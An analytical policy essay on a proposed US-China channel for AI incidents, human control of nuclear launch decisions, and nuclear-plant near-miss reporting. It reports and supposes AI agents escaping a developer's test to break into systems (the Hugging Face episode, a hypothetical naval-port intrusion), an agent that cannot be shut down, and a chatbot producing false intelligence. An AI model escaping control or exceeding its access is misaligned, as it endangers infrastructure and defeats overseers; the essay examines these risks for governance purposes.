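*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, proposes a narrower design. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American research group, published it after the Beijing summit. It describes a voluntary channel between civilian agencies for factual, technical information. Neither side would have to send anything or act on what it received. The two governments would also exchange routine messages to keep staff in practice, much as the hourly tests did on the Moscow line.

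Elmgren and Koh argue that the existing lines have four shortcomings. They are slow, since the defense link needs 48 hours' notice. The people who answer them lack technical expertise. The governments have no shared definitions or procedures for AI incidents, and they have let political disputes interfere with calls in the past.

The proposed channel would use a much stricter definition of an AI incident than the ordinary one. An incident is a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is misused or compromised, and so endangers life or property "in a way that requires an urgent large-scale response". Gradual deterioration in a model's performance does not qualify. The channel would cover misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and unintended effects across borders. It would leave clearly hostile acts by a state to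 other mechanisms, and officials would not use it to attribute attacks or exchange intelligence.

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department could lead on the American side, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government office that evaluates models and already deals with the leading developers. The State Department has experience running the American nuclear risk reduction center, which has a diplomat as director and a military officer as deputy. An AI equivalent might have a deputy from CAISI.

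China's foreign ministry could be the State Department's counterpart, supported by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. The ministry knows diplomacy but lacks technical expertise. The regulator has that expertise and is close to senior leaders, so Elmgren and Koh also consider letting it lead. That seems better if speed is the priority, because a foreign ministry official would have to ask the regulator about most messages anyway.

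Three tiers would determine when officials use the channel and how it works in each case. Elmgren and Koh drew the tiers from distinctions made by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. They also want a standard form for notices, based on existing AI incident classifications such as the OECD's reporting framework. A useful form would probably cover when the event began, what kind of system is involved, whether it is still running, what it has affected, what the sender has done to stop it and whom to call. An engineer could fill in most of this without revealing how the model works.

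### A standing dialogue

IAPS later proposed building an institution around the channel. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, gives it four functions. Officials would develop shared definitions of AI risks and incidents, routinely share information about them and about each country's rules, set notification procedures, and consult after an incident to review what had happened.

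A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives, and cybersecurity specialists from both military and civilian bodies. Godek and Elmgren took the format from the 1998 maritime agreement between the two militaries. They think its history shows that Washington and Beijing can keep a dialogue going if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get practical benefits. China has suspended the maritime talks before, so a dialogue on this model can last without meeting every year.

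The fourth function matters most for learning from near misses, because the channel alone carries only the warning. A review could also cover near misses themselves. Elmgren and Koh's definition mostly leaves these out, because an event that someone stopped in time needs no urgent large-scale response, but other companies that use the same system would still want to know about it.

### What the two governments have left open

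| Question | What the governments have said publicly | Elmgren and Koh | Godek and Elmgren |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must happen before someone sends an alert? | "AI incidents"; in Bessent's words, "serious" ones | Danger to life or property that needs an urgent, large-scale response | Officials would agree on definitions |
| Who staffs each end? | Nothing | One option: State Department and CAISI; foreign ministry and cyberspace regulator | A coordinating group with specialist subgroups |
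| How fast must the other side respond? | Nothing | Faster than on existing lines, but voluntary | Officials would agree on procedures |
| What happens afterwards? | Nothing about individual incidents; a separate dialogue on risks and benefits | Regular non-emergency exchanges | Consultation and review |

The threshold for using the channel is the most urgent of these questions. On 20 September Bessent spoke of incidents that could threaten national security, and in November he spoke of serious incidents. A stolen model might fit both descriptions, but a hospital outage caused by a faulty agent might be serious without threatening national security. The published agreement has no such qualifier. Ruhl noted in 2024 that the public AI Incident Database already had thousands of entries. If the channel carried events of that kind, its staff would soon learn to ignore it.

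It is unclear who will staff the channel, partly because the agreement's negotiators, Bessent and He, are economic officials. Elmgren and Koh's arrangement includes neither the US Treasury nor He's trade team. Someone else will probably have to be available to answer the channel at any hour, and neither government has said who.

Elmgren and Koh want neither side to take on enforceable commitments, so a rule on response time could be modest. Each country could promise to confirm receipt of a message within an hour, perhaps over a text link like the one Ruhl has suggested. This would be much easier than solving the other country's problem within an hour, which would be unrealistic to promise.

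### A stolen model

Suppose a criminal group steals the weights of an advanced American model that is very good at breaking into software. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The developer discovers the theft after three days.

Elmgren and Koh's design covers the theft of a model by a third party. The company would tell CAISI, and the State Department would send Beijing a notice describing what the model can do, when it was stolen and which software flaws it tends to exploit. Chinese officials could then warn banks and hospitals, and look for criminals running the model on Chinese computers.

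American officials who believe Chinese firms are copying American models would have a strong reason to hesitate before telling Beijing that criminals are selling a complete copy of one. On 8 September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by collecting their output, and said the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation groundless, as Lim and Kok reported.

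One compromise would be to share the software flaws and signs of attack immediately but withhold any detail that would help someone find the stolen file. Chinese hospitals could then repair their systems, though Chinese police would have less information for finding the thieves. The timing of such a notice is more a matter of days than minutes, because nobody can recall the weights once copies have spread. A fast line is less important here than a prior agreement on what the notice should include.

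The burden would also be uneven, because the American side would send most notices of this kind. Several leading Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so they have less to steal.

### A blackout in a third country

In the second case, a Chinese company's agent helps balance the electricity grid in Chile. It malfunctions and begins disconnecting substations. Some copies run on computers that the company rents from an American cloud provider, and the company cannot shut those copies down.

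The Chinese cyberspace regulator could use the channel to tell CAISI that the agent is malfunctioning, identify the rented accounts and ask for help in closing them. Minutes matter, and the request is simple enough for a standard form. The message would also protect Beijing, since American officials who saw Chinese software shutting down Chile's grid might otherwise suspect sabotage. Because the channel is voluntary, Washington could refuse, but it would have little reason to.

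Chile needs the information most but is not part of the channel. Elmgren and Koh kept their channel bilateral because the two countries lead in advanced AI and a small number of parties is easier to coordinate, though they would allow others to join later. The 1986 nuclear convention is broader and requires a government to notify any state that its accident has affected or may affect, either directly or through the IAEA. The United States and China could adopt a simple version of this rule without adding members, by each promising that when it sends the other an alert about a third country, it will tell that country at the same time.

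The case is more awkward if the regulator knows nothing at first. Chilean engineers might be the first to suspect the agent, while the company's lawyers in China are still discussing whether to tell anyone. Elmgren and Koh concede that the US and China both have underdeveloped domestic incident-reporting systems, which could cause confusion on the channel. They would start building the channel anyway, because both it and the domestic systems will take time. This seems right, provided that neither government treats the other's failure to send a warning as evidence that it is hiding something.

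### An intrusion that looks like an attack

That proviso matters most in the third case. In it, Chinese investigators find that an AI agent has broken into a port that supplies the navy, and they trace it to computers in the United States, but the agent had actually escaped from a developer's test. Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. A commentary from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) cited that incident as a reason for sustained communication between the two countries.

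Elmgren and Koh exclude clearly hostile state acts and questions of attribution from the channel. That would keep accusations off it, but in the first hours officials in Beijing would not know whether an act was hostile. If they suspected an attack, the exclusion would require them to go elsewhere just when a question might help most. Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at the same Tsinghua center, told Lim and Kok that named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures would help to clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. They can do so only if either side can ask whether a system belongs to the other without making a formal accusation.

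The American official who receives the question may not know the answer, and the more Beijing trusts the channel, the more suspicious it will find the silence. Suppose Beijing considers an accident and an attack equally likely. Suppose also, as in the earlier example of an escaped agent, that a government sends convincing evidence after 90% of accidents and that only one attacker in ten can fake it. If no such evidence arrives, the probability of an accident falls from 50% to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9), or 10%.

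But suppose Washington learns of only half of its developers' accidents in time to send a message. An accident then produces a message in only 45% of cases, and the correct probability of an accident after silence is 0.55/(0.55 + 0.9), or about 38%. If Chinese officials wrongly assume that Washington always learns of accidents in time, they will think an accident about a quarter as likely as it really is. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that a trusted channel could do harm if slow domestic reporting prevents Washington from sending a message.

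An American official could send a quick holding reply confirming receipt and saying that CAISI was asking developers to check their agents. This would help by giving Beijing a reason for the delay, but it would not prove innocence, since an attacker could send the same reply.

The port case also shows a difficulty with civilian control, because the Chinese navy might regard the intrusion as its own business and tell the cyberspace regulator little. Godek and Elmgren would include cybersecurity specialists from both military and civilian bodies, so their design suits this case better than a purely civilian desk. They would leave military AI problems in the physical world, such as a stray drone, to the existing defense links.

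### Distrust and bargaining

One reason to expect little from the channel is the rivalry between the two countries. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened restrictions on the advanced AI chips that Chinese firms can buy. Bessent said afterwards that an American lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Asia Times reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its advantage, and that they expected it to tighten its controls despite the talks.

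George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, considered the September meeting a success but thought substantive progress would come only after the two sides had built mutual trust. Sun disagreed about the order, saying that a notification system requires both governments to recognize shared vulnerabilities but does not require strategic trust first. The Moscow–Washington hotline supports Sun's view, since the two governments set it up so soon after the Cuban missile crisis.

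Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School in Singapore, thought the system would be easy to achieve but questioned whether the two governments would use it effectively. Ruhl had raised the same problem in 2024, acknowledging that Beijing had ignored crisis lines but arguing that this made it more important to build a habit of using them. Routine messages might help form that habit, but they would not test whether officials in Beijing are allowed to answer during a political dispute.

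Elmgren and Koh hope that civilian agencies will be less exposed to such disputes than armed forces, but the evidence for this is weak. The line that went unanswered in 1999 and 2001 connected the two countries' leaders, not their militaries, and Beijing suspended climate talks as well as military contacts after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022.

Elmgren and Koh say that Beijing might also use the channel as leverage, since it has sought concessions in return for joining earlier arrangements. But they argue that neither side can gain much by withholding something both need. They see signs that the two governments' fears are converging. Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict its Mythos model because of its hacking ability seems to have made the Trump administration take the risks of advanced AI more seriously. Xi has spoken of technology escaping control, and China's 2025 national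 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

The argument gives both governments a stronger reason to set up the channel than to keep it open. Washington and Beijing may fear a future AI accident about equally, but during a dispute over Taiwan, one of them may decide that suspending the channel would show anger without giving up much. Keeping the channel low-profile would offer some protection, since a government gains little publicity by suspending an exchange between technical staff that few people follow.

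### What an alert gives away

An alert can also expose the sender's weaknesses, most obviously when it reports a stolen model. Elmgren and Koh's limit to factual incident information reduces this risk, as does voluntary participation. But a voluntary channel lets each government withhold its most embarrassing accidents, which may be the ones most likely to alarm the other.

An alert is worth sending when the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds the harm the disclosure itself would do. If the alert lowers the probability of a dangerous misreading from *a* to *b*, the misreading would do harm *L*, and the disclosure would do harm *C*, this condition is (*a* − *b*)*L* > *C*. Negotiators can do little to reduce *L*, but they can lower *C* by agreeing on a short reporting form that omits the details of a model's design. Evidence that the recipient can check raises *a* − *b*, but it may also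 raise *C* because it usually reveals additional information.

This is a good argument for a modest agenda. The Brookings Institution held a discussion in October on how to run the dialogue, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), and Brookings authors have recommended keeping the talks narrow and technical. Engineers can share methods for shutting down a runaway agent without first settling whether chip controls are fair. The drawback, as Harjani's comments suggest, is that competition would continue to push companies to take risks much as before. He also pointed out that the private sector was missing from the arrangement. Godek and Elmgren's proposal to give industry representatives a subgroup partly answers him, but competing companies may be as reluctant as governments to disclose their failures.

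Even a narrow agenda needs agreement on what to report. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, has pointed to the lack of shared criteria. Without them, an American official might report an escaped agent as a loss of control, while a Chinese official might classify a similar event as an ordinary cyberattack and not report it. Both would be following the rules as they understood them, but the Americans might conclude that Beijing was hiding accidents.

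Godek and Elmgren put definitions first among their four functions, but officials could spend years negotiating a general definition. It might be quicker to start with known cases. Each government could take the same ten past incidents, including the one at Hugging Face, decide separately which would have justified an alert, and compare answers. Negotiators could then use the disagreements to refine the threshold for an alert, and neither side would have to disclose new failures.

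## Human control of nuclear launch: the 2024 statement and what followed

Officials would use the incident channel after an AI system had gone wrong. Almost two years before the two governments agreed on it, President Biden and President Xi had tried to prevent a machine from deciding to start a nuclear war.

### One sentence from Lima

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's account, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed that their governments should consider the risks of military AI carefully and develop it prudently and responsibly. China's account was worded nearly the same.

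The 2024 sentence on human control is a political statement in two press releases, and neither president signed anything, so it does not legally bind either country. It does not define "human control" or set out a procedure for checking compliance, and a later president could drop it without formally withdrawing from anything.

The sentence nevertheless took years to prepare. The Brookings Institution's *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* traces it to five years of unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. Such talks, which diplomats call Track II, mostly involve scholars and former officials, who can try out an idea without committing their governments.

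Before a leader decides whether to use nuclear weapons, other people and machines have to detect a possible attack, identify it and list targets. The Lima sentence covers only the leader's decision. A government could let an AI model classify satellite data, estimate the enemy's intentions and rank the targets without breaking its word, as long as a person gave the order. The sentence also doesn't cover conventional weapons, although a conventional strike on a nuclear base could easily start a nuclear war.

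Some of these omissions concern things that armed forces already do. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarizes a workshop of 30 specialists, who broadly agreed that AI was already present in nuclear command systems, mainly in early warning and signals processing. In the United States, this AI is older, rule-based software that combines data from several command centers. The participants did not know whether the government was considering generative models like those behind chatbots. They worried least about AI in maintenance and logistics, and more as it came closer to the leader's decision, especially where nobody would have time to check its output.

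### Earlier promises and Russia's absence

The United States had already promised more than this on its own. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the President's decisions on nuclear use. The United States, Britain and France adopted similar wording that year in a joint paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Britain separately promised to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons, however it used AI.

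The word "informing" makes the 2022 formula considerably broader than the Lima sentence. An officer who watches a warning display and reports what it shows is informing the President's decision, so the 2022 formula arguably protects that officer's job, which the Lima sentence does not.

Congress has since written a version of the principle into American law. Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for 2025 calls for a human in the loop in nuclear decisions, as AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) notes. A statute is harder for a new president to discard than a predecessor's statement.

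By the February 2025 workshop, all five major nuclear powers except Russia had made some statement of this kind. Russia's published nuclear doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for its president, which formally amounts to human control, but it does not address AI.

In 2025, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it in December. The United States and Russia both voted against it. The United States had already accepted human control in its own policy and law, so it was evidently not rejecting that principle. Governments often oppose a resolution because they dislike the forum or some of its other clauses. Russia may have had similar reasons, but it has made no commitment of its own that would help outsiders tell.

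### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent reported a much broader understanding on military AI. In his words, AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, he counted this understanding among the trip's main achievements and said competition over AI would not affect it.

Bessent's account also covers conventional war, but its wording is imprecise. He once said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but at other points he limited this to "major" actions or operations. He can hardly have meant "any" literally, because warships already carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. "Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", because it would cover a sailor who presses a button when a computer prompts him to.

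China does not appear to have confirmed the 2026 understanding. Xinhua reported a general call by Xi for coordination on AI safety, which is compatible with what Bessent described but far less specific. The evidence for the understanding so far is one American official's interview, whereas in 2024 the two governments published matching sentences.

| Function | Joint Western paper, 2022 | Lima statement, 2024 | Bessent's account, 2026 |
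|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to use nuclear weapons | Covered | Covered | Covered, as a major military action |
| Detecting a nuclear attack | Covered if critical to informing the decision | Not covered | Unclear |
| Analyzing intelligence or advising on nuclear targets | Covered if critical to informing the decision | Not covered | Unclear |
| Ordering a conventional attack | Not covered | Only a general call for prudence | Covered if "major" |

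### Missiles aimed at the ocean

Rival leaders had made unverifiable promises about nuclear weapons before. In January 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced that by the end of May neither country would routinely aim its long-range missiles at the other. Clinton and President Jiang Zemin made a similar pledge in Beijing in June 1998.

American crews carried out the first pledge by aiming their missiles at the open ocean, so that one launched by accident would land in the sea instead of on a Russian city. This was a real gain, but crews could restore the wartime targets within seconds or minutes. Bruce Blair, the former missile officer, also argued that a Russian missile launched by accident would automatically switch back to its wartime target. If he was right, the Russian half of the pledge offered little protection against the accident it seemed designed for.

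Neither side could check the other's settings, which were stored in the missiles' computers. Clinton nonetheless told American audiences many times that no Russian missiles were pointed at their children. The pledge with China probably changed even less in practice, since China was then thought to keep most of its warheads apart from its missiles.

The Lima statement is just as hard to verify but somewhat harder to reverse. A crew can retarget a missile almost at once, while a government that wanted a machine to launch its weapons would first have to build and test the connections. If it had already built them in secret, it could switch them on just as quickly. An outsider would therefore want to know whether such a system exists, but the statement does not prohibit anyone from building one.

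### Petrov and the warning that nobody decided on

Advocates of human control usually cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at a satellite warning center south of Moscow in the early hours of 26 September 1983. His screens showed one American missile launch, then four more. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov reported a false alarm because he thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew the satellite system was new and unreliable. Years later, he said he had thought there was about an even chance that the attack was real.

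Petrov had no authority to launch anything. If he had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to decide what to do, and the ground radars would have shown them no missiles. So he was an early barrier to war but probably not the only one, though a false report from him would have left his superiors very little time to decide.

The Lima statement would not have required a human in Stanislav Petrov's role, because he worked on warning and the statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union could have replaced him with a program that sent its assessment straight to the General Staff, and a human would still have controlled that decision.

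The same difficulty affects the other two cases in the Brookings commentary. During NATO's Able Archer exercise in November 1983, the American general Leonard Perroots advised his superiors not to load real warheads in response to Soviet nuclear preparations, which was a judgment about intelligence and alert levels. In the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy rejected conventional air strikes, although nearly all his advisers wanted them. Brookings concludes from the Cuban case that the ban on AI starting a nuclear war should extend to conventional strikes on nuclear weapons. The argument applies beyond such strikes, because all three men showed restraint in decisions that the Lima sentence doesn't cover.

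The cases are also weaker evidence against machines than they first appear. An engineer could have programmed Petrov's main inference, that five missiles are too few for a real first strike. Brookings supposes an AI trained on the doctrine of the time, which would have favored retaliation, but concedes that a very good system might have chosen restraint, perhaps more reliably than some people. The advisers who urged Kennedy to attack Cuba were also human. A program would have had more trouble with Petrov's other reason for doubt, his knowledge that the satellites had problems, unless someone had supplied that information.

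The Soviet military learned from the event only partly, and in secret. Engineers investigated the fault and changed the system. Petrov's superiors praised him at first, then reprimanded him for failing to fill in his logbook, and the public did not hear of the alarm until the 1990s. Petrov thought that rewarding him would have embarrassed the satellites' designers.

### Perimeter

The Soviet system Perimeter, which entered service in 1985, is the closest anyone is known to have come to automating nuclear launch. It was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike killed the leadership. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Blair, the retired Soviet officer Valery Yarynich and the journalist David Hoffman.

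By their accounts, Soviet leaders would have switched Perimeter on in a crisis. Sensors would then have monitored for the light, ground shocks and radiation of nuclear explosions, while the system checked whether it was still in contact with the General Staff. If it had detected explosions and lost contact, authority to launch would have passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They would have fired rockets that flew across the country transmitting launch orders to the surviving missiles. The designers also considered a fully automatic version, but the Soviet Union did not adopt it. A Russian missile commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service.

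Whether this counts as human control depends on how much choice the officers in the bunker had. They could have refused to launch, but they would have been cut off from their commanders, with only the system's readings as evidence of what had happened above ground, and their instructions in that situation were to launch. The last free decision might have been the leader's, when he switched the system on hours earlier. The wording agreed in Lima would permit this arrangement, since a person would still fire the rockets.

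Yarynich defended Perimeter on grounds of safety. A leader who is sure that retaliation will follow even if he dies has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning and can wait to see whether the missiles are real. This could have mattered a great deal on a night like Petrov's. The argument assumes that the sensors would not mistake some other disaster for a nuclear attack during a crisis. Safety is thus one reason a government might want some automation without being reckless, and a promise of human control alone gives that government no other way to protect its ability to retaliate.

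### The Chinese cargo ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported the clearest recent case of an AI error nearly leading to the use of armed force. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program, and the military began preparing to intercept the ship.

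*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the fullest summary of how the error spread. An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, whose familiar format apparently made it look like ordinary finished analysis.

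Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation. They found the mistake only just before the boarding was due, according to the CNN extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026).

The account is detailed and plausible, but it depends on four anonymous sources and no official has publicly confirmed it. Only some of the sources vouched for particular details, such as the aircraft. In one source's opinion, the report "almost started a war", though boarding a merchant ship does not usually lead to war. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Pentagon did not respond to CNN and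 that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately respond.

If the account is accurate, humans were involved throughout this near miss. A human analyst asked the question and passed on the answer, officers planned the operation, and humans would have boarded the ship. The Lima statement did not apply, because nobody was considering nuclear weapons. Bessent's version might have applied if boarding counts as a major operation, but the United States would have complied with it even if the boarding had gone ahead.

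Somebody's decision to go back to the original intelligence was the safeguard that worked. After the false alarms of 1980, American commanders had made the equivalent check compulsory for missile warnings. The military had no comparable rule for chatbots. CNN found that different organizations used different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output. The Pentagon's general principles do require its AI to be traceable and reliable and its personnel to exercise appropriate judgment. But it has also been rushing to adopt AI. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to make the military an "AI-first" force.

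With no incident channel yet in place, the boarding would also have left Beijing to judge whether the Americans had made an honest mistake or invented a pretext. Chinese officials would have known, or could soon have found out, what the ship was carrying, and few governments would readily believe that an American chatbot had got the cargo wrong.

The public learned of the episode from journalists months after it happened. Four days after CNN's article, IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reported that three senior senators had demanded investigations into reported AI failures in military and intelligence operations.

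### When the human believes the machine

Human control protects against a machine's error only if the human has some chance of noticing it. Automation bias is people's tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop discussed research in which people followed a machine's directions even when they could see good reasons not to. Participants also worried that people who rely on machines gradually lose the skills needed to correct them.

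Chatbots may make this worse. Defense One (2026) described a Wharton study in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results, and relied on the model's judgment even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". The size of the effect in a command post is unknown, because the subjects were not officers trained to doubt a warning display.

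In March 2003, an American Patriot air-defense battery near the Iraqi border classified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen. A human controlled the decision but did not have the time or information to make a different one.

A more accurate AI tool can even increase the danger if reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors. Suppose, using invented figures, that human analysts produce ten seriously wrong reports a year and reviewers miss 5% of them, so an average of 0.5 get through each year. The analysts then adopt an AI tool that cuts the number of wrong reports to four. If reviewers come to trust the tool and miss 20%, 0.8 get through each year, but a military that measured only the tool's accuracy would count the change as a success. In this example, the tool improves safety only if reviewers miss less than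 12.5% of the wrong reports.

Adding more people does not necessarily help. If two reviewers each miss one error in ten and work independently, they will both miss the same error only one time in a hundred. If the second reviewer sees only a polished summary that the first approved, the chance that both miss it may stay close to one in ten. The officers who received the report about the Chinese ship seem to have been in roughly this position until someone went back to the source material.

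The time available to decide matters as much as independence. According to AI Frontiers, leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify and answer a nuclear attack. It argues that maneuvering hypersonic weapons could cut this to less than 10 minutes, because they come much closer before anyone detects them. Supporters of AI in nuclear command hope that faster analysis would give leaders back some of this time. Participants in the Federation's workshop feared that it might instead encourage leaders to decide sooner.

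### Cheap talk

The AI Frontiers article comes close to calling the Lima statement cheap talk, the economists' term for a promise that requires no sacrifice and that nobody can enforce. It argues that Biden and Xi could agree easily because neither would ever have considered letting AI decide on a launch. Leaders do not give up a decision this important, and authoritarian leaders are the least likely to. In China, only Xi, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, can authorize a launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

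This argument has considerable merit, but Perimeter is a counterexample. Soviet leaders were as unwilling as any to share power, yet they built a system to transfer launch authority automatically because they feared they would die before they could order a launch. A Chinese or American leader with the same fear might be tempted to do likewise. The procurement study is reassuring about what the Chinese military has openly requested, but it would probably not reveal a secret program.

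Statements that can't be verified or enforced can also be informative when both sides want the same thing. If neither leader wants a machine to start a war, neither has much reason to lie about it, and saying so publicly may slightly reduce each side's suspicion of the other. Participants in the Federation's workshop thought this suspicion could be dangerous in itself, since a government that wrongly believes a rival has automated its launch system may act more hastily in a crisis.

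AI Frontiers raises a more serious objection, that fear of AI launching missiles distracts from likelier dangers. It cites a King's College London study in which language models turned to nuclear weapons 95% of the time in simulated international crises, but considers such results largely irrelevant because no leader would put a model in charge. It argues that arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of AI-enabled weapons are more worrying, since any of them could lead a human to start a nuclear war. The cargo ship fits this argument much better than it fits the Lima statement.

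Defenders reply that the statement gives officials a standard to build procedures on. The Federation's report recommends turning human control into technical requirements, training and doctrine, and keeping AI out of the most sensitive functions, such as launch authority. It also recommends checking whether a simpler change could gain the same decision time at less risk. At the time of the workshop, participants knew of no agreed American guidance for judging where AI belongs in nuclear command.

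For warning and intelligence, such procedures could simply require analysts to mark which parts of a report an AI system wrote and to attach the original evidence. They could also require officers to see data from a second, independent source before moving any forces. Commanders could run exercises with deliberate AI errors and record how often staff notice them, which would replace the invented miss rates above with measured ones. None of this needs China's agreement, and it would be useful at home whether or not Beijing can verify it.

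No procedure of this kind has publicly followed from the Lima statement in two years, so the criticism that it was just talk is largely fair for now. An obvious next step would be for Beijing to accept the 2022 formula, which refers to "informing" the decision. That would be simple to draft but hard to negotiate, because China is still building its missile-warning system and would have to discuss, at least in outline, what information its machines give its officers.

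## How nuclear power plants report and share near misses

Civil nuclear power has one of the fullest systems in any industry for reporting errors caught before they cause harm. American operators and regulators built much of it after they failed to pass on a warning from one plant. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and stopped the pumps that were replacing the lost water. They noticed before the core was damaged. Eighteen months later, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the operators made the same mistake and about half of the reactor's core melted.

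### The valve and the water level

Babcock & Wilcox made both reactors. Water under high pressure carried heat from the core to steam generators, where a separate supply of water, the feedwater, took the heat away. At Davis-Besse the feedwater stopped. The water around the core grew hotter and expanded, and the pressure opened a relief valve above the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the system's pressure steady. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, recounts in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the valve stayed open after the pressure had fallen.

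The water level in the pressurizer then rose, although the reactor was losing water, because steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water up into the tank. Operators had learned to judge how full the system was by that level and, above all, never to let the tank fill completely, so they stopped the emergency pumps. After about twenty minutes they realized that the valve was open, blocked the leak and restored the water. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, so the core was producing little heat.

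Three Mile Island's Unit 2 reactor was running at 97% power when its feedwater pumps stopped, 36 seconds after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, according to the President's Commission's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*. A relief valve stuck open, and as the water level in the pressurizer rose, the operators cut back the flow from the emergency pumps. More than two hours passed before anyone blocked the leak.

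### Where the warning stopped

Several people had understood the danger in the meantime.

| Who | What they knew | How far the warning got |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Kelly, engineer at Babcock & Wilcox | Operators might stop the pumps too early | A memo of 1 November 1977, which another department dismissed |
| Bert Dunn, head of emergency core cooling at Babcock & Wilcox | The same mistake at higher power could damage the core | A stronger memo in February 1978, which stalled over a technical objection |
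| Carlyle Michelson, engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a customer | The level could rise while the reactor lost water | Babcock & Wilcox had his analysis in 1978 but sent out no warning |
| James Creswell, inspector at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | The Davis-Besse event raised wider safety questions | Two of the agency's commissioners heard him out six days before the accident |

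Kelly suggested telling the company's customers. In sworn testimony published by the NRC, Dunn confirmed that he and Kelly had discussed the concern and that it arose from the Davis-Besse event. But a different department, Nuclear Services, was responsible for training and written procedures. According to Devanney's *A Little Background*, one of its staff replied that the operators had done the right thing, since everything had come out all right. Devanney has little sympathy for Nuclear Services and partly blames a turf war. Even so, the reply closely matches the reaction to lucky escapes that Dillon and Tinsley found in their experiments.

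Detection and reporting had worked reasonably well. The plant's owner had told the NRC about the event, and both the agency and the manufacturer had looked into it. But the warning from the engineers who had worked out what the event meant did not reach the people who could change the instructions at other plants. A short instruction on when to leave the emergency pumps running would probably have been enough, because the pumps at Three Mile Island were working until the operators turned them down.

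### An hour, a working day, two months

The NRC adopted new reporting rules in 1983. The first, *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, requires a plant to notify the agency's operations center within one, four or eight hours. The second, *Licensee event report system*, requires a written report within 60 days of discovery. Both appear in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.

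| Deadline | Main triggers |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | The plant declares an emergency, or its staff make an authorized departure from its technical specifications (the limits within which it must operate) |
| 4 hours | Staff begin a shutdown that those limits require; emergency cooling water enters the reactor, or should have; the protection system shuts down a running reactor; the company plans a news release on a safety matter |
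| 8 hours | Serious degradation of the plant's safety barriers; a genuine signal starts one of the listed safety systems; a fault that could have prevented a vital safety function; a major loss of emergency communications |
| 60 days | Written report on most of the above, and on other faults such as a single cause that disables equipment in several safety systems |

Most of these triggers don't require any harm. A plant must report a fault that could have stopped it from shutting down the reactor or removing its heat, even if neither was needed at the time. It must also report when emergency cooling should have started and did not. The rules leave out some small failures. If one pump breaks while an identical one is ready to do the same job, the plant generally does not have to report the broken pump as a lost safety function.

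During an event, the plant must also immediately tell the NRC about any "plant behavior that is not understood". This rule would have required Derivan's crew to report the rising level before they could explain it.

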